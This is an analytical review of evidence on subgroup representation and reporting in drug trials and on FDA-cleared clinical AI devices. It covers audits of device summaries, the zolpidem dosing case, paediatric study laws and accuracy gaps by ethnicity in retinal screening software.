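How much this matters depends on how often drugs work differently between groups. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Drug Disposition and Response* (Ramamoorthy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 10% of new drugs approved from 2014 to 2019 showed differences by race, ethnicity or genetic traits that vary in frequency between populations, compared with about 21% of those approved from 2008 to 2013. These include differences in how much of the drug reaches the blood, which do not always change its effectiveness or safety.

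The fall from 21% to 10% might mean that recent drugs act more uniformly across groups, or that companies had too little data to find differences. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how large a difference each drug's trials could have detected. Without that information, readers also can't conclude that the other 90% of drugs work alike in every group. Ramamoorthy and colleagues note that when companies enrol too few people from a group, assessments of risk and benefit for that group can remain incomplete.

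### AI devices in FDA's public summaries

FDA normally publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises, and most audits of AI devices use these summaries. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. Only 31 (4.5%) described the demographic make-up of the study's patients. Sixty summaries (8.7%) gave performance separately for at least one kind of subgroup, which Lin and colleagues call a bias assessment. Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity.

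More devices had results by group than a description of the groups, probably because Lin and colleagues counted a device as describing its patients only if the summary gave race or ethnicity. I infer this from their sorting all 31 by the share of minority participants. If so, the 4.5% doesn't measure how many summaries gave patients' sex.

Fewer than half of the summaries gave the number of patients, and only 24% gave the device's sensitivity. Where the number of patients was given, the median was 300. In a study of that size, a group that makes up 12% of the patients has 36 people. Even if half of them had the disease, 18 cases would be too few to reveal anything but a gross failure.

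FDA's list includes scanners that use AI to produce clearer images as well as software that detects disease, so not every device on it needs a sensitivity figure. A reasonable target for subgroup reporting would therefore be somewhat below 100% of devices, but far above 8.7%.

The share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onwards. Lin and colleagues chose 2021 as the dividing line because FDA made recommendations that year on transparency and on monitoring bias. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices dates from January 2025, so it cannot explain the earlier rise. Journals, researchers and FDA reviewers were all paying more attention to bias by the time of the rise, and comparing two periods cannot separate their influence.

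Reporting of patients' demographics continued to improve for devices authorised in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 of them and found that the summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. An earlier review of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 had found race or ethnicity in 3.6%. These figures show only whether the summaries described who was in the study. The 2025 paper did not count how many summaries gave results by group, and it found that only 29% gave both sensitivity and specificity even for all patients together.

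A third audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), scored 519 summaries against a wider list of principles for trustworthy AI, including fairness, explainability and traceability. The summaries mainly reported technical performance, and the audit found no significant link between the year of clearance and how much a summary disclosed. The wider list may explain the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, since companies could have begun to report results by sex without disclosing more about anything else.

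### AI products in journals

Journal articles about AI products are less closely tied to FDA and usually describe their patients in more detail. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products and found that 77 gave both patient numbers and performance by group. Those 77 studies covered 52 products. For the other 200 products in the review, no published study gave both for any group.

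Studies reported patients' sex far more often than their race or ethnicity. Of the 453 studies left after excluding those of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing the sexes does not apply, 366 gave the number of men and women, and 59 gave performance for each. Only 45 of the full 545 studies gave patients' race or ethnicity, and 12 of those acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group. Eight studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

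The table puts these figures beside those from FDA's summaries.

| Audit | Records | Gave patients' sex | Gave patients' race or ethnicity | Gave results by sex | Gave results by race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, 1995 to 2023 | No figure | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | 43.5% | 15.5% | Not counted | Not counted |
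| Walston and colleagues | 545 journal articles, 2010 to 2024 | 81% | 8% | 13% | 1.5% |

Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time. The odds that a study gave results by group rose by an estimated 4% a year (95% confidence interval −4% to 13%). Over ten years, that range would mean anything from the odds falling by a third to more than tripling, so the data do not rule out substantial progress. The estimated odds of giving results by race fell, but only a handful of studies gave them, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

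NIH's inclusion policy also applies to some AI research, because researchers often use NIH grants to develop and test AI models. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 90 NIH-funded studies of AI for eye disease, published from 2020 to 2023. About half reported patients' sex and 46% reported race. The share reporting race was 11% in 2020, 72% in 2021, 18% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. Nearly half of the 90 studies came out in 2021, so the other years' figures rest on few studies. Still, these NIH-funded studies did not consistently report even basic patient demographics.

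### What missing results mean

A summary or article without results by group does not show that a product works badly for anyone. The developer may have tested every group and found no difference, or may have tested none. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, another audit based on FDA's website, acknowledges that companies may have given FDA information that never became public.

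Downing and colleagues found analyses by group for most drugs because FDA publishes its reviewers' own assessments, which explain how they examined the evidence. The device audits relied on summaries that are often much less detailed. If device reviewers also ask for results by group, as FDA's draft guidance recommends, the true share of AI devices with such results could be well above 8.7%. But nobody outside FDA and the companies can tell how far above, and a hospital choosing software for a mostly Hispanic community has only the published results. Walston and colleagues point out that current regulations do not require companies to publish the evidence they submit for approval.

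Published results may also be a biased selection, since a company has more reason to publish a subgroup result that makes its product look good. Walston and colleagues found no sign of this. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer and studies whose authors had ties to it were each about as likely as others to report results by group. Both estimates were imprecise, though, and how often companies report subgroup results is weak evidence of which results they leave out.

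### Why enrolment changed before analysis

In drug research, enrolment of women improved well before analysis by sex did. The same gap appears in areas that the rules barely cover. *Sex-Based Representation and Outcome Reporting in Thoracolumbar Burst Fracture Research* covers 491 reports on a type of spinal fracture. Of these reports, 94% gave the number of women, but only 11% gave any result related to sex.

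Since 2016 NIH has also asked the scientists it funds to consider whether sex matters to their research question, in animal as well as human studies. Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex* describes an audit of 574 studies from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 61% included both sexes, compared with 49% in 2019, but only 44% of the studies with both sexes analysed or reported results by sex. Only 283 of the 574 were purely human studies, according to EARA's *Sex specific inclusion in US research is still insufficient*. Clinical research probably did better than the overall figures, because human studies in the audit were much more likely than animal studies to include and analyse both sexes.

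Part of the explanation is that enrolment is much easier to check. NIH receives an enrolment plan before it awards any money and a count every year afterwards, but it had no comparable record of analysis until the changes that followed GAO's report. Analysis by group also costs more, because a trial may need several times as many patients to produce informative subgroup results. Researchers have little to gain by publishing an estimate too imprecise to interpret.

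Cost does not explain the gap for AI. Most of the researchers in Walston's review already had each patient's sex and the software's answer. Calculating sensitivity separately for men and women would have taken them very little time, yet only 59 of 366 published the results. Small samples may have discouraged some, but a result with a wide confidence interval is still useful to anyone combining studies. A requirement to publish would therefore cost AI developers far less than an equivalent one would cost a drug company, provided that it did not also require high statistical power.

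Requiring researchers to report by group does not ensure that they compare the groups correctly. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026, *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*) examined 200 recent studies whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex or gender. Fewer than a quarter presented statistical evidence consistent with the claim. These studies were selected for their titles, so they are likely to include more false claims than subgroup analyses in general. Their errors are a reason for any rule on clinical AI to require the underlying numbers, such as how many diseased patients each group had and how many of them the software found. Other researchers could then compare the groups themselves and pool the results with those of other studies.

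## Natural experiments, surveys and drug cases: did such rules change outcomes?

Enrolling more women and publishing more results by sex help patients only if they change what companies develop or what doctors prescribe. No published study appears to link the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 to better health in women or minorities. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Representation and Extrapolation* (2022) that the consequences of low enrolment "have not been rigorously studied". In *Do Female Researchers Increase Female Enrollment in Clinical Trials?* (2022), Gupta calls the evidence of harm to women suggestive.

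Even a large benefit from the Act would be hard to detect, so this does not mean that it failed. The Act covered all new NIH-funded research from the same date, so there were no comparable exempt NIH trials to measure it against. It also left out most commercial research. In the trials that Alsan and colleagues took from ClinicalTrials.gov, private companies were the main sponsor of 36% and federal agencies of 3%, although many university-sponsored trials also use NIH money. Few researchers published the subgroup results that might have changed treatment.

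Even the rise in women's enrolment is hard to attribute to the Act. Gupta cites a review of trials in the New England Journal of Medicine from 1994 to 1999 that found no improvement in the balance between the sexes. The rise in Gupta's own data came a decade or more after the Act, with women's share of participants going from 40% in 2003 to 50% in 2018. Other things were changing too. Within the same disease and year, trials led only by women enrolled about 5 percentage points more women than trials led only by men.

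The best-known case of research on women changing medical practice is the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large NIH studies of women past menopause. In 2002 one of its trials showed that a common combination of hormones raised the risk of breast cancer, and doctors then prescribed it much less. But NIH began the project in 1991, before the Act, and enrolled only women, so it is an argument for funding research on a neglected group, not for regulating who takes part in other trials.

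### What the exclusion of women cost

There is better evidence about the opposite policy. Michelman and Msall (2022), in *Sex, Drugs, and R&D*, studied FDA's 1977 guideline, which kept most women under about 50 out of early drug trials until 1993. They treated the guideline as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some products but not others, as a researcher might do on purpose.

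In their model, a company deciding whether to develop a drug uses early trials to judge whether it is promising enough to justify much larger late trials. If the drug is for a disease that mainly affects women, and the early trials enrol only men, the company learns less about its intended patients. It can run extra early trials or go ahead with the late ones at greater risk of failure. Either choice raises the expected cost, so some drugs for women stop being worth developing. Companies could not easily enrol older women instead, because they usually kept older adults out of early trials to save money.

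Michelman and Msall then linked biomedical patents to commercial data on drug development and to FDA's approvals. Interest in women's diseases might have changed after 1977 for other reasons, so besides comparing drugs for women with drugs for men, they used biomedical patents for things other than drugs, which the guideline did not cover, as a comparison. A general loss of interest in women's diseases should reduce both kinds of patent, whereas the guideline should reduce only drug patents. They estimate that the guideline opened a 14% gap between the sexes in drug innovation.

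This design can support a causal claim if nothing else held back drugs for women without also holding back other inventions for women. Lawsuits over DES, a drug that had harmed children in the womb, multiplied in the same years and could have had that effect. The 14% also refers to patents, which companies usually file just before phase 1, when most drugs still have a high chance of failing. If companies mainly dropped their least promising projects, the loss of usable medicines was smaller than 14%.

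The study is good evidence for lifting a ban, but it does not show what happens when a regulator requires companies to enrol a group. A company that is free to enrol women and chooses not to has presumably decided that the information is not worth the money. Forcing it to enrol them would raise the cost of development, and in the study's model higher development costs are what reduced the number of drugs for women. The added cost would matter most for a drug with a small market. Patents after 1993 would not settle the question, because FDA lifted the ban and Congress passed the NIH Act within weeks of each other.

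Regulators have never barred any group from the test data of clinical AI, so a rule requiring subgroup evidence would impose a duty rather than lift a ban. This natural experiment did not test that kind of rule.

### How doctors and patients judge a trial

Alsan and colleagues asked whether the people in a trial affect who uses the drug afterwards. In their model, doctors and patients allow for the possibility that race affects whether a drug works:

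estimate for a Black patient = m × (estimate from Black participants only) + (1 − m) × (estimate from all participants)

where m is the probability, in the doctor's mind, that race matters. The fewer Black participants a trial has, the less it can shift the first estimate away from the doctor's earlier belief.

Suppose a doctor believes, before a trial, that a drug has a 50% chance of working, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 100 patients. A trial of 1,500 people then finds that the drug works in 70% of them. The trial does not publish results by race, so the doctor assumes the same success rate in every group. The doctor's estimate for a Black patient rises to 61% if 1% of participants were Black, 66% if 15% were, and 68% if 30% were. The estimate for a White patient is about 69% in all three cases. Most of the gain comes from the first few Black participants, and adding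 White participants to a mostly White trial barely changes the estimates.

The researchers tested the first part of this on doctors. They emailed 12,192 American primary care doctors, half of them in areas with large Black populations, and 137 completed the survey. Each doctor rated eight diabetes drugs that they knew were hypothetical. Each drug had a trial of 1,500 patients. The researchers randomly varied the share of Black participants, from 0% to 35%, and how much the drug lowered A1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months.

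When the share of Black trial participants rose by one standard deviation, doctors' intention to prescribe the drug rose by 0.11 standard deviations, about half the effect of a similar rise in the drug's efficacy. Given how the researchers drew the shares, one standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so a 10-point increase raised the average doctor's intention to prescribe about as much as a further fall in A1c of 0.2 percentage points. The effect was close to zero among doctors who rarely saw Black patients and rose steeply with the share of Black patients in a doctor's practice. Doctors who treated Black patients were less willing than others to prescribe drugs tested on unrepresentative samples, however effective the drug, but this gap disappeared when the samples were representative.

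The second experiment used a real combination drug for high blood pressure that a company had tested at two sites. Fewer than 1% of participants were Black at one site and 15% at the other, and the drug worked about equally well at both. The researchers recruited 139 Black and 136 White people with high blood pressure and told each about one of the two sites, chosen at random. Black respondents who heard about the second site were 20 percentage points more likely than those who heard about the first to expect the drug to work as well for them as it had in the trial. White respondents' answers did not change significantly. With about 70 Black respondents in each half, the margin of error is roughly 16 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

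The experiments are good evidence that representation changed the answers, because the researchers assigned the information at random. It is less certain that representation changes behaviour, because only 1.8% of the invited doctors started the survey, and a doctor who sees the racial make-up of eight trials in a row may guess what the study is about. Two findings suggest the answers were sincere. In a follow-up, the researchers gave doctors $5 to divide between two campaigns, and those who had responded more to representation tended to give more to the one that recruits minority participants. In real prescribing data, Black patients were more likely to receive new drugs that companies had tested in more representative trials, though such drugs may differ in other ways.

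Both experiments measure trust and willingness to use a drug, and neither tests whether the drug works in Black patients. Respondents saw only an average result and the share of Black participants. If 15% of a trial's participants were Black and blood pressure fell by 15 points on average, the drug could have done nothing for the Black participants and lowered everyone else's blood pressure by 17.6 points. A rule that required representation without subgroup results could therefore raise trust in a drug that should be trusted less.

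Trust in most drugs would probably be justified. Alsan and colleagues point out that, among the approvals in the audit by Green and colleagues that reported results for Black patients, 98% showed no difference in benefit and 91% showed no difference in side effects. If most drugs do work equally well in Black patients, doctors who hesitate to prescribe them may be denying those patients effective medicines. But many of these comparisons included very few Black patients. Alsan and colleagues conclude that hesitation is not clearly a mistake, since how a drug works is often not fully understood and a patient's circumstances can affect how the body handles it.

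### Why companies still enrol few Black patients

Companies have a reason to run representative trials if these increase sales to Black patients, but Black people make up 5% of participants in the median trial and 13.6% of the American population. Alsan and colleagues attribute this mainly to cost. Recruitment is the most expensive part of late trials, and a slow trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Recruiting outside the usual networks takes extra staff and new relationships with clinics. Companies rarely disclose these costs, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. Three survey firms quoted them prices 4% to 130% higher for Black respondents than for White ones. In September 2020 Moderna announced that it would slow enrolment in its COVID-19 vaccine trial to include more minority participants, and its share price fell 8%.

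Past exclusion also makes recruitment harder. People who have seen few patients like themselves in trials expect less from a new drug, so they are less willing to join the next trial, which then also has few of them. In a separate survey experiment, Black patients who saw a representative trial were more willing to take part in future research and rated the researchers as more trustworthy.

A company that breaks this cycle pays the whole cost, while its competitors' later trials get part of the benefit. Each company acting in its own interest will therefore enrol too few people. This is a good economic argument for a rule or a subsidy, and a partial answer to the objection that a duty only adds costs.

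Federal funding alone does not ensure that Black patients are well represented in trials. Cancer and HIV both have large, federally funded trial networks, but Black patients are well represented in HIV trials and poorly represented in cancer trials. Alsan and colleagues attribute this to the way the HIV networks involve affected communities from the design of the trial onwards and place sites in and around safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Other differences between the two diseases could also matter.

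AI developers who test software on stored images avoid much of this cost, but those who work only with large academic centres may end up with the same gaps.

### Zolpidem

The sleeping pill zolpidem, sold as Ambien, is the usual example of what happens when researchers neglect women. FDA approved it in 1992 at the same dose for both sexes and halved the recommended dose for women in 2013. According to *Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023), NIH's leaders used the case in 2014 to build support for the policy on considering sex in laboratory research.

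An FDA reviewer noticed a sex difference before the drug was approved, although Sandberg and Verbalis (2013), in *Sex and the basic scientist*, asked why researchers had discovered it only after the drug went on sale. The People's Pharmacy's *Does Sex Matter?*, which draws on a CBS television report, quotes the reviewer's note that the results "suggest a gender-related difference" and gives women's blood levels as 45% higher than men's. Gupta reports that women made up 37% of the trial behind the approval. The data therefore revealed a difference in blood levels, but FDA still approved the same dose for both sexes.

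The cut also did not result from a rule on including women. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Intermezzo, a low-dose version of zolpidem for people who wake in the middle of the night. FDA rejected Intermezzo twice, in part because patients might still be drowsy when they drove in the morning. The company, Transcept, ran a driving test with 20 men and 20 women and found no clinically significant impairment four hours after the dose, although one woman, the lightest participant, fell asleep while driving. FDA was still not satisfied and noted that women had higher blood levels of the drug on average. In November 2011 Transcept proposed halving the dose for women, based on a new analysis of existing data, and FDA approved the drug. The same analysis showed that the lower dose also worked in men, but Transcept did not propose it for them.

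FDA then extended the idea to the other zolpidem products. FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) sets the level at which zolpidem may impair driving at about 50 nanograms per millilitre of blood. The table gives the share of patients above that level about eight hours after a dose.

| Product and dose | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, 10 mg | 15% | 3% |
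| Extended release, 12.5 mg | 33% | 25% |
| Extended release, 6.25 mg | 15% | 5% |

The figures for the 10 mg dose come from trials with about 250 people of each sex, far fewer than a trial would need to detect a difference in car accidents. They support a difference between the sexes, but sex is a crude guide to risk, since 85% of women stayed below the threshold on the 10 mg dose and a quarter of men exceeded it on the 12.5 mg dose. FDA therefore told manufacturers that labels should advise doctors to consider the lower doses for men too. The new dose for women is a starting point, and FDA says a doctor can raise it to the old dose if the lower one does not work.

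Several pharmacologists think FDA was wrong to halve the zolpidem dose for women. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) reports that women cleared the drug from their blood 35% more slowly than men, but that in road tests neither sex drove worse eight hours after a 10 mg dose. In laboratory tests, the drug's effect at eight hours did not differ from a placebo's. No trial had found a difference between the sexes in benefits or side effects. These pharmacologists think the lower dose risks leaving women with untreated insomnia. No other country had made the same change, according to *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, which covers reports from South Korea up to 2019.

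Women cleared the drug from 236 millilitres of blood a minute and men from 364, so by a rough calculation the same dose gives women about 54% more exposure. Half the dose gives them about 23% less exposure than men get from the full dose. Halving the dose therefore overcorrects for the average difference, which may be reasonable if FDA's aim was to protect the minority of women with very high drug levels.

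The two sides also disagree about whether body weight explains the sex difference. Zhao and colleagues describe five studies in FDA's files. Three showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, but none did after adjustment for weight. *Zolpidem and Gender*, however, reports that weight did not explain women's slower clearance, and the Center for Women's Mental Health at Massachusetts General Hospital also describes the difference as independent of weight. If weight were the main cause, dosing by weight would protect light men as well as light women.

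The road tests do not show whether women with zolpidem blood levels above FDA's threshold drive dangerously, because a test of 20 women on the 10 mg dose would include only about three such women. FDA inferred the danger from blood levels and had no direct evidence that women's slower clearance of the drug caused them to have more accidents.

Advocates of dosing by sex see zolpidem as the first of many cases. *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women* notes that doctors prescribe most drugs at the same dose for men and women, and that the FDA approved many of them before 1993, at a time when trials had too few women. *A roadmap for sex- and gender-disaggregated health research* cites recent observational studies in which women seemed to get the full benefit of some drugs at lower doses than men. Still, very few drugs have different recommended doses for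 each sex.

A new label may also fail to change what doctors do. *Gender Differences in Prescribing of Zolpidem in the Veterans Health Administration* (2019) found inappropriate prescribing of the drug to veterans, particularly women.

### Drugs withdrawn from the market

In January 2001 GAO concluded that eight of ten prescription drugs that companies had withdrawn from the American market since 1997 had posed greater health risks to women than to men. Campaigners have repeated the figure ever since. According to Sandberg and Verbalis, women were at greater risk of damaged heart valves from the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, and of torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, from the antihistamines terfenadine and astemizole.

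GAO cautioned that women may have suffered more harm from four of the eight drugs, including the appetite suppressants, simply because they took them much more often than men did. Accounts of the report often omit this caveat. Both sexes widely used the other four drugs, including the two antihistamines, and women still suffered more harm. Sandberg and Verbalis note that women account for 70% of reports of torsades de pointes caused by drugs that affect the heart's rhythm. Women's risk is therefore 2.3 times men's if equal numbers of men and women take such a drug, but the same as men's if women are 70% of those who take it.

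The firm evidence of a higher risk to women covers four of ten drugs in one four-year period. *A roadmap for sex- and gender-disaggregated health research* notes that no update appears to exist.

Including more women in the trials would probably not have prevented these withdrawals. If a drug causes a dangerous heart rhythm in one woman in 10,000, a trial with 1,500 women has a 14% chance of including at least one case, and one case is not enough to show a difference between the sexes. Larger trials in women might have revealed a milder warning sign, such as a change in heart tracings, but rare harms usually emerge only after many people have taken the drug.

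A second GAO report, in July 2001, found that women were sufficiently represented in new drug testing, according to *Twenty years and still counting*. But about a third of companies' applications did not meet FDA's requirements for presenting results by sex.

### Requirements and rewards for studies in children

*Should Pregnant People Be in Clinical Trials?* reports that 94% of pregnant people use medicines, but only 0.8% of drug trials include them. It summarises a modelling study by Bilinski and Emanuel (2025) that estimated the value of trials in pregnancy in several past cases. A thalidomide trial could have prevented 99.6% of the birth defects the drug caused. Earlier trials of COVID-19 vaccines in pregnancy could have prevented 8% of maternal deaths in 2021. The delay in using the HIV drug dolutegravir led to an estimated 3,228 deaths. In each case the trials would have been worth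 more than their cost of about $100 million.

These estimates come from a model, and Bilinski and Emanuel acknowledge that their size depends on uncertain assumptions. They also concern cases where the missing evidence turned out to matter. Still, the thalidomide estimate is striking because FDA had that drug in mind when it excluded women from early trials in 1977. DIA Global Forum's *Invisible in Evidence* attributes such exclusions to a dislike of uncertainty, which makes leaving people out feel safer than including them.

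The same proposal recommends copying American law on drugs for children. The World Economic Forum's *Prescription for Change* (2025) also presents paediatrics as a successful example that women's health could follow. Children were once in much the same position as women under the 1977 guideline, since companies rarely tested drugs on them and doctors guessed the dose from adult results.

Congress first tried rewarding companies for paediatric studies. Since 1997, a company that carries out the studies FDA requests has received six more months of protection from generic competitors. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, that protects up to $500 million of revenue. The company gets the extension even if the studies show that the drug does not work in children, so the risk of a negative result is less of a deterrent.

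FDA began requiring drug studies in children in 1998, but a federal court struck down the rule in 2002 because FDA lacked the authority to impose it. Congress granted that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. A company that applies to sell a new active ingredient, or an existing one for a new use, must now assess it in children unless FDA waives or postpones the requirement. Unlike the NIH Act, this law requires drug companies themselves to provide evidence about one named group.

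The law does not always require full trials in children. If the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, FDA can extrapolate the drug's effectiveness from adult trials. The company then usually has to study only the right dose and the drug's safety in children, though it sometimes also has to confirm the response in a small trial. FDA asks for more evidence when the similarity is doubtful. It has relied at least partly on extrapolation for most of the drugs in the programme.

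The two laws have added information on children to the labels of more than 1,000 products, including different doses for children, warnings about side effects, and findings that the drug did not work in them. This is much better evidence of an effect than anything available for the 1993 Act, because FDA can trace each label change to particular studies. However, the label changes do not show how many children recovered sooner or avoided harm. They also do not show how much of the effect came from the requirement and how much from the reward, since many companies responded to both.

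### Japan's demand for local data

Japan went further, and until the late 1990s its regulators generally expected companies to repeat their main drug trials in Japanese patients, however good the foreign evidence was. In 1998 Japan adopted an international guideline, ICH E5, which lets a company extrapolate foreign results after a bridging study, a smaller trial that tests whether Japanese patients need a different dose or respond differently. Regulators can waive the bridging study if they have little reason to expect a difference.

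In the mid-2000s, a new medicine typically reached Japanese patients two to three years after it reached Americans, a delay known in Japan as the drug lag. The demand for local data, which was meant to protect these patients, was one cause, because companies often began Japanese trials only after they had finished the foreign ones. The regulator also had too few staff to review applications quickly.

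In 2007 the health ministry encouraged companies to include Japanese patients in global trials from the start, so that they could collect local and foreign data together. Over the same period the regulator more than doubled its staff. The delay fell to about a year by 2010, but because the two changes overlapped, it is unclear how much each contributed.

A local test of diagnostic software on stored images should cause much less delay than a bridging trial, unless the software's value depends on how doctors respond to it.

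Small foreign companies later began to leave Japan out of their plans altogether. In December 2023 the health ministry advised companies that they generally no longer needed a separate phase 1 trial in Japanese people before including Japan in a global trial, unless there was a particular safety concern.

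## Accuracy studies: does clinical AI perform differently across groups?

Japan required local trials because drugs might work differently in its patients. The case for a similar requirement for clinical AI depends on how often software performs worse in one group than in another, and by how much. Researchers can measure this by running the software on patients from several groups and checking its answers against the same reference standard. The most useful tests use products that hospitals can already buy and include enough patients with the disease from each group.

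### Eight retinal products in London

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. England's National Health Service (NHS) regularly photographs the retinas of people with diabetes, and up to three trained graders examine each set of photographs. Software could do the first round of grading and pass only the suspicious cases to people.

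*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial products on the same photographs, taken at 201,438 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The researchers invited 25 companies whose products had or might have a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, and eight took part. White patients made 32% of the visits, south Asian patients 39% and Black patients 17%. No company had trained its software on these photographs or could see the human grades. The study compared each product's results with the final human grade for the worse eye.

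The researchers needed about 200,000 visits to get similar precision in all three ethnic groups for proliferative retinopathy, the rarest and most dangerous stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. The study is in effect a population-specific validation of eight products in three groups.

The table gives each product's sensitivity for referable disease, which is disease serious enough to refer the patient to a hospital eye clinic. False alarms are the share of visits without referable disease that the software flagged. The intervals for the gaps are approximate, calculated from each group's published interval.

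| Product | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, south Asian | Sensitivity, Black | White minus Black, in points (95% interval) | False alarms, White | False alarms, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 7.3 (5.9 to 8.7) | 32.5% | 23.6% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 7.1 (5.8 to 8.4) | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 89.3% | 87.4% | 5.0 (3.8 to 6.2) | 25.2% | 26.7% |
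| Remidio | 87.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 2.5 (1.2 to 3.8) | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.1) | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.5% | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.6% | 84.0% | −1.5 (−2.9 to −0.1) | 10.0% | 16.3% |

Six products found a larger share of the disease in White patients than in Black patients, and two did the reverse. Among Black patients, the difference between products was larger than any of these gaps. Retmarker found 80.3% of their disease and EyeArt found 98.5%.

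DRISTi's sensitivity for referable disease was 87.2% overall but 83.9% in Black patients. The NHS expects human graders to exceed 85%. If it held software to the same standard, DRISTi would pass on its overall figure despite falling short in Black patients.

False alarm rates help explain the gaps. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged White patients more often than Black patients whether or not they had the disease, so these products may give White patients higher scores. Lowering the threshold for flagging would then catch many of the missed cases in Black patients, but would also cause more false alarms. OphtAI and Remidio both missed more disease and raised more false alarms in Black patients than in White patients, so they seem to be worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones in Black patients. Lowering their thresholds would add to the false alarms.

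Differences in disease severity between groups can also produce a gap in sensitivity. Mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina accounted for 76% of the referable cases. Retmarker detected 79.5% of these mild cases and about 97% of the more advanced ones. If mild cases made up 60% of referable disease in one group and 90% in another, its sensitivity would be 86.5% in the first and about 81% in the second, even if it performed identically in both groups at every stage.

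Differences in case mix probably don't explain all of the London gaps, because sensitivity for mild cases alone also differed between groups, typically by less than 5 percentage points. In advanced disease the differences were usually below 2 points. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products showed no systematic bias by ethnicity. This fairly describes the results for patients in most danger of losing their sight, but it fits the results for referable disease as a whole less well. The reference standard is also weakest for mild disease, where human graders often disagree.

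The first-round human graders showed no sign of missing advanced disease more often in Black patients than in White patients. They referred 97.6% of proliferative cases in Black patients and 94.1% in White patients, a difference that could be partly chance. The study's main results do not compare the graders' performance across patient ethnicities for mild cases, where most of the software's gaps arose.

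Age made a larger difference than ethnicity for several products. MONA found 90.2% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Graders also did worse with older patients, recognising 99.4% of active proliferative disease in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest, probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs. DRISTi did better with older patients, with 79.4% in the youngest group and 88.9% in the oldest.

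Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some of the 17 companies that did not take part may have feared poor results, and that those that did may have trained their software on similar populations. The gaps among all retinal products on sale could therefore be larger than those measured in the study.

### One retinal system in new populations

Researchers have tested Google's retinal system, which was not one of the eight, in several countries. Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, ran it on 1,682 photographs of 864 Aboriginal patients from one clinic in Perth, Australia. Three American retina specialists agreed on a reference grade for each photograph, and another specialist graded the same photographs for comparison. Some of the researchers worked for Google.

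The system found 98.0% of eyes with more than mild retinopathy (95% confidence interval 96.5% to 99.4%), and the specialist found 87.1% (83.6% to 90.6%). Specificity was 95.1% for the system and 97.0% for the specialist. The system missed eight of the 217 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the specialist also missed seven of those.

The study shows how much data population-specific validation can require when the claim is modest. Chia and colleagues wanted to show that sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was above 90%, assuming it was actually 95%. They calculated that they needed 183 affected eyes, and they found enough in seven years of stored photographs from a single clinic. Most patients contributed both eyes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of separate patients would provide. The main results also exclude about a fifth of the photographs because the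 system, the specialist or the panel could not grade them.

In earlier studies of the same system in India and Thailand, sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy ranged from 88.9% to 96.8% and specificity from 92.2% to 95.6%. No single study has compared the three populations, and the reference standards may differ. Still, the system has performed well in several groups unlike the American and European patients on whom developers usually test first. Without the system, many Indigenous Australians also get worse care than a specialist's reading, since almost half do not have their eyes screened as often as national guidelines recommend.

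### Mammography

Studies of mammography software have found clearer racial differences in false alarms, where women are recalled for further tests they do not need, than in missed breast cancers.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a system's own accuracy. The study ran Google's mammography system on the images of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. It counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody had noticed at the first screen. By this strict standard, the system found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader.

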